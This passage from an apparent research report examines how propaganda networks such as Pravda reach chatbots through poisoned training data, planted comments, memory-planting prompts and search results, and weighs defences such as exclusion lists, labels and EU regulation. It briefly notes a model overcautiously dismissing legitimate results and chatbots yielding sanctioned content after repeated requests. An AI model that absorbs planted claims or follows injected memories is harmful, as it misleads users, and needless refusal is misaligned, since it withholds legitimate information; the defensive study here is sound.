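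A regular posting rhythm shows automation, but legitimate news feeds are automated too. An operator can also disguise this rhythm by adding random delays or stopping the software at night. Simultaneous changes across supposedly independent accounts are more informative, unless a fault or a new rule on the platform affected them all.

Links from Wikipedia to a campaign's sites can show where it has gained a foothold. DFRLab's *The Pravda network* reports that activity linking to the network on Wikipedia and X grew exponentially after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The researchers published the data so that others could check it. Counting links isn't enough to distinguish a planted link from an editor's careless choice of source. Wikipedia's edit histories can help, because an account that only adds links to one network looks very different from a regular editor who added a single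 link.

Outside Wikipedia, false alarms are common. The sites that ISD found linking to the network included The Washington Post and NewsGuard, and only 5% of the English-language sites it reviewed were connected to the Russian state. A search for links also misses claims laundered through other sites. If a blog copies a Pravda story and Wikipedia cites the blog, the network's address does not appear on the Wikipedia page.

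### Accounts and the text they generate

A developer can link accounts by how people use them. In the Burke Institute case, the request to hide signs of Russian origin was suspicious in itself. The Russian prompts for English posts and the use of VPNs were not, because many bilingual people write in one language and publish in another, and anyone in Russia needs a VPN to use ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls such activity a "gray zone", in which a request to translate a text or build a website could be innocent or part of an operation. The company's investigators therefore look for patterns across many interactions. A shared identifier is much stronger evidence of a link than similar behavior. For example, in a hacking case from the same report, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent fraudulent messages.

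When investigators search other platforms for sentences that the model wrote, a match of 20 unusual words is convincing, but a match on a slogan means little. Operators also change the text before posting it. In a Russian operation that OpenAI calls Stop News, a French video caption contained "ces" where ChatGPT's translation had correctly used "ses", so an exact search for the original sentence would have missed the caption. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably transcribed it from the audio.

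Researchers without account data can try to recognise AI-written text by its style. The newspaper study suggests that a good detector raises few false alarms, since it flagged only five of 4,344 articles from 2022, nearly all of which must have predated ChatGPT. But when the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate articles into 12 languages, the detector's estimate of the likelihood that AI had written them fell by 0.13 on average, which is a serious weakness against networks that translate everything. Operators also follow public discussion of the signs of AI writing. After people began to treat the long dash as one, a scam network asked ChatGPT to leave it out.

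*Propaganda Forensics* used other stylistic features, including vagueness, opinion in place of reporting and a lack of sources. These may help distinguish a campaign's articles from mainstream news, but plenty of sincere commentary has them too.

Account data also don't show what operators do on other platforms. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT users behind a probably Chinese operation that criticised the Philippine president, among others. The Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found part of the same network still posting on X.

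### Searching the training data

The simplest check on a training corpus is to count pages from known propaganda sites. VIGINUM has published a list of the Pravda network's domains. But even a good list goes out of date. In the autumn of 2024, the network moved its sites to subdomains of one main address, so a count by site name would have shown dozens of sites disappearing and dozens of new ones replacing them.

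Copies on other people's sites are a bigger problem, as the study of Chinese state media showed. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes a similar case in Slovak FineWeb2, a public collection of web text for training models. Hundreds of unrelated-looking domains, many apparently hijacked, carried the same health and lifestyle articles. Their addresses all began with "slo." and contained Russian words in Latin letters, which indicated that someone had translated Russian articles in bulk. The translations were fluent enough that ordinary quality filters would not have caught them.

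That network looks like spam, but a propagandist could use the same method. No single domain needs to contribute many pages, so a list of the largest sources would not reveal such a campaign. Defenders would be more likely to find it by searching for the repeated address pattern or for near-identical articles on unrelated domains.

Comparing successive crawls shows how a phrase spreads over time. If a phrase appears on three domains in one Common Crawl release and 300 in the next, someone may have planted it. But a real news event or a change in which sites the crawler visits can produce the same jump, so a defender would have to compare the phrase with others on the same subject and check whether established outlets used it too.

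### Why a fluent article gets through

Developers designed most of the filters described earlier to remove junk, such as very short, repetitive or badly written pages. An article that falsely claims a minister owns a secret villa can pass all the filters if it has normal paragraphs, correct grammar and a plausible headline, because none of them checks whether the claim is true.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports a simulation in which 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived filtering after text extraction, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The researchers did not consider this difference significant. Removing duplicate documents did not affect survival, probably because each planted comment was a small part of an otherwise distinct page.

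A classifier that looks for propaganda itself can be less accurate on some models' writing than on others'. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) tested a detector on propaganda and ordinary articles written by three models. The detector caught 77% of Llama 3.1's propaganda but also flagged 14.4% of its ordinary articles. It caught 99% of GPT-4o's propaganda with no false alarms. It also caught 99% of Mistral 3's propaganda, but wrongly flagged 24.5% of its ordinary articles.

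When propaganda is rare in a training corpus, false alarms at this rate would far outnumber correct detections. If 100 of 10,000 articles were propaganda and the detector performed as it did on Llama's texts, it would flag 77 of them along with about 1,426 of the other 9,900 articles. Only around 5% of the flagged articles would be propaganda. The ordinary Llama articles that the detector wrongly flagged also contained more rhetorical techniques on average than those it passed (2.6 against 2.2), so a strict filter would tend to remove passionate but honest opinion pieces and could miss false reports written calmly.

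Once a model has been trained, defenders can try to trace an answer by searching its training data for the same sequences of words. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's own models, whose training data are public. A long and unusual match suggests where the model may have learned a phrase, but a stock expression will match thousands of pages unrelated to any campaign. The method misses claims that the model has paraphrased, and outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude because they don't have the training data.

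### Reading the chatbot's answers

Asking a chatbot a question only once is a poor way to detect a planted claim. If the chatbot repeats the claim in 20% of its answers, a single attempt will miss it 80% of the time. Eight attempts, the number GDI used, would all miss it about 17% of the time (0.8⁸) if the answers are independent. They may not be independent if the search service keeps returning the same pages.

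Asking a chatbot the same question in several languages can help show where it found a claim. If the claim appears only in answers to Polish questions, and the network published it only in Polish, that is some evidence that the chatbot got it from the network. But state media may also have covered the story in Polish, so the tester has to check what other sources were available.

Marker claims, details that appear on only one network, make it easier to identify the source. The Pravda network's translation errors or an invented figure could serve as markers. A marker loses its value once fact-checkers or journalists repeat it, and ordinary stories that the network copied from TASS don't contain one. A test that relies on markers will therefore raise few false alarms but miss many planted claims.

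Researchers also need to identify sources that a chatbot uses but doesn't cite. Mistral Large consistently provided citations, but Claude Sonnet 5 didn't always cite the pages it used, so GDI's researchers had to read its answers to work out its sources. Counting only links would have missed some of Claude's sources, even though Claude read more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral did. The state outlets Claude read included TASS and RT or Sputnik, which GDI never saw Mistral read.

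Reading an assistant's answer helps defenders detect a campaign only if the answer names or closely echoes its source. Records of every search the assistant ran and every page it opened would be more complete, where developers make them available. But defenders still couldn't tell from these records how much each page influenced the answer.

### Instructions and memories

An assistant's developer or a company's security team can scan links for prewritten prompts. Phrases such as "remember" or "trusted source" in a link that opens an assistant are a useful warning sign, and Microsoft found 50 promotional prompts in links like these. Defenders can also scan web pages for hidden text addressed to an AI system. People need to check the results of both scans, because an article about prompt injection may quote a malicious instruction and a productivity website may offer a harmless prompt that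 contains "remember".

Besides the gaps in language coverage described earlier, keyword searches miss well-disguised instructions, like the fake user reviews that got false memories into assistants.

Defenders can catch some of these campaigns by checking the assistant's stored memories, whatever wording the attacker used. A note that the user trusts a particular news site is suspicious if the user never said so, but a planted preference can look exactly like a real one. If the software recorded which document or link was open when it saved each note, a user could trace a suspicious memory, and a developer could look for the same preference appearing in many accounts after a visit to the same page. That would also raise privacy questions, since memories can contain very personal information.

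### Who is behind a campaign?

Most of these methods show that sites or accounts are linked. Establishing who directs them is harder, because state operations, marketing firms, spammers and sincere partisans all copy text and automate their posts. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) describes a system that grouped similar stories and inferred which websites were spreading them together. It identified a coordinated network of right-leaning sites that posed as American local newspapers, all run by the company Metric Media. The method does not show whether a government is involved.

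| Possible operator | Evidence that would point to it | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A state | Orders or payments from officials; staff or servers shared with a known state operation | Agreement with a government's views |
| A marketing firm | Contracts; political work alongside adverts for unrelated clients | Skill at search engine optimisation |
| Spammers | Scams, adverts or links for sale; subjects chosen for search traffic | Machine translation from Russian |
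| Sincere partisans | Identifiable people who publish openly and write their own material | Links to state media |

These categories overlap, because a state can hire a marketing firm. The users behind Stop News produced both pro-Russian articles and adverts for unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI considered this consistent with a company that sells covert influence operations alongside ordinary advertising. The mix of content helps defenders identify the type of operator, but not who paid for the political work.

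The TigerWeb case shows how attribution can become less certain at each step. VIGINUM had a "high degree of confidence" that the Pravda sites and the 2022 sites used the same infrastructure, and it confirmed TigerWeb's involvement, but it only hypothesized that TigerWeb had a state-linked client. DFRLab found an online review from the Crimean portal praising TigerWeb for building it, and took this as a sign that TigerWeb had a client. But Yevgeny Shevchenko was running the portal before TigerWeb was registered as a company, so he could have written the review to advertise his own firm.

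Investigators express their certainty in words that readers may interpret differently. The American intelligence agencies' standard defines "very likely" as a probability of 80% to 95%, and treats confidence in the underlying evidence separately. OpenAI judged that the Burke Institute accounts "very likely" originated in Russia but gave no number. In another case, it reported behaviour similar to that of Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, and some of the same videos, but said that it had found no technical links. Specifying which evidence is missing, as OpenAI did here, is more useful to readers than giving a confident label.

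Agreement between teams should raise confidence only if they worked separately. The American Sunlight Project found many unreported Pravda subdomains on its own at about the same time as VIGINUM and DFRLab. By contrast, reports that all start from VIGINUM's published list would repeat any mistake in it.

Shared lists and datasets still help, because developers can compare them with their crawls and search logs. *SWARM* (2026), a multilingual dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, is particularly relevant to chatbots that search the web. Common frameworks fit these campaigns less well. OpenAI classifies some hacking cases with the LLM ATT&CK scheme, but the categories it cites describe what a model did for an attacker. The Breakout Scale measures spread across platforms and human audiences, so a page with ten visitors would rank at the bottom even if a chatbot had repeated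 it to thousands of people.

Published evidence also lets others correct a rating. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their material without the site owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

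## What keeps planted claims out of answers?

Once investigators have linked a set of sites to a campaign, a developer can block those sites from its chatbot's search results. This is one of the few countermeasures that researchers have tried on a commercial model.

### Exclusion lists

In October 2026 GDI reported a test that excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches and compared 34 matched answers with and without the exclusion list. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and one with it. Agreement with the contested claims hardly changed, at 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other.

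GDI considers these numbers, which equal 29% and 38%, too small to show a difference. A test of this size could easily miss a real change of 20 percentage points. The list may have helped a little, done nothing or made things slightly worse. The test does show that a developer can remove nearly all the known sites and still get answers that agree with those sites' claims. GDI wrote in its announcement of the study that users and developers could "reduce or even eliminate this risk", which is more than this result supports.

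The most likely explanation is that the same claims reach the model through other sites. When the Russian defence ministry announces the capture of a village, state agencies report it and other sites can copy their reports. Blocking a list of sites does not block copies published elsewhere. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom, saw this happen when it asked chatbots for material from Russian state outlets. ABC Color's *ChatGPT, Gemini y otros chatbots permiten acceder a medios rusos sancionados* (2026) reports that Vibe, Mistral's assistant, could not open the sites of RT or Sputnik, but then found Sputnik's content on the social network VK and RT's through an application connected to Telegram. The testers had asked for those outlets, but an ordinary search can return the same copies by accident.

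A list might also remove a useful warning. In GDI's main audit, Claude's answer noted that every report it had found about the capture of Volnoye came from Russian state media. If a list hides TASS and Sputnik, the search may return only an obscure site that repeats the claim without naming its source. The model then has no sign that the claim came from state media. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need a larger test that records which pages replace the blocked ones.

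Lists also need constant maintenance, because an operator can register a new address in minutes and defenders then have to find the site, establish who is behind it and add it to the list. The Pravda network alone had 182 addresses in early 2025, about as many as GDI's list has entries, and it has since added countries and languages. Developers could share the work of maintaining a list, but the more widely they circulate it, the sooner operators will learn which of their sites to abandon.

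### Who decides what goes on a list?

Critics often object that exclusion lists amount to political filtering, because whoever compiles one decides which sources a chatbot may read. A list containing only Russian and Chinese sites would look like a political choice, even if every site belonged there. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to list Clock Tower X's sites, which look like separate organisations but disclose Israel's role. Blocking all of South Africa's Sunday Independent because it published the fictitious Dr Godsin would clearly be excessive.

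A developer could answer part of this objection by basing its exclusion list on what sites do, such as hiding their owners or inventing authors, and by publishing its criteria and letting sites appeal. TASS wouldn't be on that list, because it doesn't hide that it belongs to the Russian state. This seems right, since a user may have good reason to ask what the Russian government says. GDI itself accepts that a chatbot can use state-aligned sites if it names them and puts their claims in context. Exclusion is better suited to sites that conceal who they are, and sites that are open about it can be labelled instead.

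Developers say they already do some filtering. After Demos published its study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, OpenAI said it had teams working to limit low-credibility sources and covert influence operations, and Anthropic said it had a team for foreign influence operations, according to *Pētījums* on the Latvian site Lasi.lv. Neither reply, as reported there, included figures on how well this works.

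### Cleaning the training data

Blocking a site at the search stage does not affect text that a model has already learned. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues propose three ways to keep planted comments out of a corpus, but they did not test any of them. Their experiments covered only measures that developers already use.

| Measure | Evidence from Graf and colleagues |
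|---|---|
| Removing duplicate documents | No effect on the survival of planted comments |
| Standard filters | 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed, against 7.2% with the original comments |
| Rewriting pages with a model | Removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of claims favouring a company |
| Later fine-tuning | Cut the shift in the largest model's preferences from 19.0 points to 2.6 |
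| Treating comments separately | Proposed only |
| Weighting pages by provenance | Proposed only |
| Comparing crawls over time | Proposed only |

The first proposal is for the software to delete comments before it extracts a page's text, or to filter them more strictly than the rest of the page. This looks promising because the comments are where the attacker writes. If it caught 90% of the planted comments that now get through, the share of successful attempts would fall from 0.13% to 0.013%, and an attacker who wanted 250 comments in the corpus would need about 1.9 million attempts instead of 190,000. But on a forum or a question-and-answer site, the users' posts are the main content, so deleting them all would remove a lot of useful text from the corpus.

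Under the second proposal, a developer would flag pages where anyone can post without logging in, or give them less weight in training. A page with half the weight might appear in the training data half as often. The lower weight would reduce the influence of planted comments, but also of the articles above them. Small newspapers and blogs may be more likely than large publishers to leave comments open, and in some languages they supply much of the reliable local reporting. Giving their pages less weight could widen the gaps in coverage that propagandists exploit.

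The third is to compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat the page as riskier if new comments have appeared. On its own, this would flag almost every active comment section, since honest readers also post between crawls. It would be more useful combined with a search for the same text on many unrelated pages. Attackers could also evade the check by waiting, since a comment that appears in both copies no longer looks new.

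Website owners could prevent some planting by requiring a login, limiting how often people can post, or using moderation tools that detect repetitive comments. WordPress is used on 85.2% of the pages where Graf and colleagues found comments. If every WordPress site blocked automated posting, the share of crawled pages open to this attack would drop from 3.4% to about 0.5%.

Developers could test all three proposals without posting anything online. Graf and colleagues have published their code, so a developer could run the same altered pages through a modified filter and count how many planted comments and how much genuine text it removes. The proposals wouldn't do much about text on an operator's own site, and they wouldn't stop state media articles that other websites have copied. Such copies made up most of the Chinese state material that Waight and colleagues found in training data.

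### Labels and independent confirmation

A developer can also leave a doubtful page in the search results and change how the assistant uses it. Naming the source helps but isn't enough, as GDI's question about Volnoye shows. One of Mistral's answers began with "Yes", stated that Russia had taken the village and cited the Russian defence ministry without a caveat. Claude also attributed the claim to the ministry, but added that it had found no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or from groups that monitor the front.

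A good label would also say who controls the source. Chatbots seldom do this, as Alyukov and colleagues found with citations of the Pravda network. These studies examined chatbots' answers but not their readers, so they can't show how much a label changes what people believe.

GDI recommends that assistants make clear when no more reputable outlet has confirmed a claim. A stricter rule would stop the assistant from stating a claim as fact until two independent sources support it. But counting sites alone would help propagandists. In the product experiment by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was much easier to mislead with three apparently independent pages than with one. The assistant would therefore have to check whether the pages share an owner or an original source, which is difficult even for human investigators.

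The rule also hurts honest publishers. Suppose an assistant finds 100 obscure claims, each from a single site, and 80 are true reports by local newspapers. If it refused to repeat any of them, it would block 20 false claims but also withhold 80 true ones. If it instead attributed each claim to its source and said that nobody has confirmed it, readers would still see the true reports, though some would ignore the caveat.

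In the study of research agents described earlier, telling the agents to be critical more than halved the share of runs with a false conclusion. This is the best experimental evidence that an instruction can help. The experiment used planted scientific data, so the improvement might be smaller for a report from a war, where the user can't expect peer review.

### When should a chatbot decline to answer?

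If only one side in a dispute has published anything, an assistant can say that it doesn't know. This avoids repeating that side's claims, but it can easily go too far, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons even when the search results contained no planted pages.

A rule to abstain whenever sources disagree would be worse, because it would let a propagandist suppress a true answer by publishing a claim that contradicts it. Some of the answers that Alyukov and colleagues collected already presented Pravda's claims as one side of conflicting reports, which makes the network seem more credible than it is. It is better to check whether a reliable source would normally have covered the event. The lack of a report from the Institute for the Study of War counts against the claim about Volnoye, but it would not be evidence about the Tolvik waterworks, which the institute wouldn't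 normally cover.

Search services could help the assistant recognise these situations. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines display warnings for queries that fall into a data void and pass them on to the chatbots that use their results. Search engines already show such warnings, but inconsistently, and little is known about whether chatbots receive or use them. Researchers could test the effect fairly simply by asking an assistant the same questions with and without the warning, including some obscure questions with true answers to see whether it becomes too cautious.

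### Filling the gaps

These measures help a chatbot handle a lack of reliable information, but they don't produce more of it. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search companies work with reputable news organisations to fill data voids in advance, and they call for more support for journalism and academic research.

The evidence that publishing corrections works is mixed. Fact-checking articles seem to help when they are in a model's training data, but chatbots still gave Full Fact misinformation despite its corrections. Coverage of Thomas Germain's hot dog hoax may have strengthened the false claim in one chatbot's answers. A correction probably has the best chance if it uses the words people search for and puts the denial at the start, where a short extract will include it.

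News organisations also can't cover every false claim, because a claim invented in minutes may take days to check. They would need to know which ones people ask about. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which could show the topics where demand for information exceeds supply. Publishing a detailed list of these topics would also help propagandists choose what to write about, so it may be safer to share it with selected newsrooms first.

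Even if a newspaper fills a gap, its crawler settings or paywall may stop the chatbot from reading the article. Newspapers understandably restrict access because they pay for the reporting, and GDI says that 60% of searches now end without a click, so the reader may never visit their site. A publisher can partly resolve this by admitting a company's search crawler while blocking its training-data crawler, and could also put short corrections outside its paywall. Neither option funds the reporting, so a lasting solution probably requires licence fees or public funding, particularly in small languages where few readers can support a newsroom.

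### Do EU sanctions cover chatbots?

The EU sanctioned RT and Sputnik in March 2022 and later added other outlets. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024) explains that the sanctions make it illegal to host or broadcast the listed outlets' content to people in the EU, including on social media. Enforcement has been weak, as DFRLab found when it looked at copies of this content on Pravda sites.

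RSF tested seven chatbots in June and August 2026 by asking them for content from six sanctioned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts without consistently mentioning the sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Gemini and Vibe refused at first but provided the content after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused every time, which RSF takes as proof that complying with the sanctions is technically possible.

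That is true for explicit requests like these, but complying is much harder when a user asks an ordinary question and the search returns an uncredited copy of an RT article. RSF did not test that situation, so its results are evidence about sanctions rather than planted claims.

The legal position is less clear than RSF's criticism suggests. Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Chatbots können Sanktionen russischer Medien umgehen* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban on distributing RT's videos also covers freely accessible websites. According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, RSF relies on this ruling because it extends the restrictions to others who republish RT's content, directly or indirectly. A chatbot that supplies long excerpts on request is arguably doing that, while one that mentions a TASS report to say that nobody has confirmed it is acting more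 like a newspaper. As these outlets describe it, the ruling doesn't settle at what point between these two cases a summary or citation becomes illegal.

Whether a chatbot may use a sanctioned source also depends on the type of sanction. Freezing a company's assets, unlike banning its broadcasts, does not by itself forbid others to quote it.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, imposes extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot with that status. OpenAI says ChatGPT's search function has about 159.1 million monthly users, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service"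 because it can answer a prompt with or without searching the web (Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes its reasoning).

OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public security. It will also have to pay for a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* puts the maximum fine at 6% of global annual turnover. But the company has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These duties don't yet apply, so RSF's call for an investigation into whether OpenAI is failing to prevent systemic disinformation risks is partly premature.

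It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA's duties will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the chat function doesn't always search the web, and that the Commission might not treat it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't, the duties would clearly cover a planted page that ChatGPT retrieves, but perhaps not a planted claim learned in training.

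The DSA lets approved researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks, and this access could matter more than the fines. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. Other researchers could ask OpenAI for data on how often ChatGPT retrieves pages from a known propaganda network, which no outside audit can measure.

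### The AI Act and foreign-agent laws

The EU's AI Act can require OpenAI to manage risks, be transparent and provide technical documentation, depending on how the law classifies its models, according to Mondaq. Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content. A summary might reveal a large propaganda site among the sources, but it would be unlikely to expose comments scattered across thousands of other sites. None of these duties makes a company directly liable for a false answer. Experts cited by Centrum.cz say that providers only have to be transparent and reduce the risk of spreading disinformation.

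Foreign-agent laws place duties on the propagandist. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), for example, binds the firm Clock Tower X but not a chatbot that summarises the firm's pages without the disclosure notice. Covert operators such as the Social Design Agency ignore such laws. Requiring assistants to pass on disclosure notices would help with declared campaigns, and regulators could check compliance by giving an assistant pages that carry a notice.

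### Should the law require more?

There are two main arguments for legal duties. First, a company that makes its chatbot more cautious may lose users to a rival that answers everything, and a law would bind both. Second, developers hold the search records outsiders need to judge how serious the problem is, and have voluntarily published very little from them.

But a duty to keep propaganda out of answers would require somebody to define propaganda. A company facing large fines would probably block too much, including accurate reports from small outlets. The Russian assistant Alice is an example of what can happen when a company has to satisfy a government that wants its own version of events repeated. Alyukov and colleagues also warn that panic about disinformation can lower trust in credible media and increase support for repressive policies.

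These objections are strong against rules about what a chatbot may say, but much weaker against rules about what its developer must record and disclose. A regulator could require a company to record the web pages its chatbot retrieves to answer questions, report how often known covert sites appear among them, and let independent researchers check the figures. The regulator would not have to decide whether any answer was true. To protect users' privacy, the company would have to separate the list of pages from the conversations that led to them, because people tell chatbots personal things.
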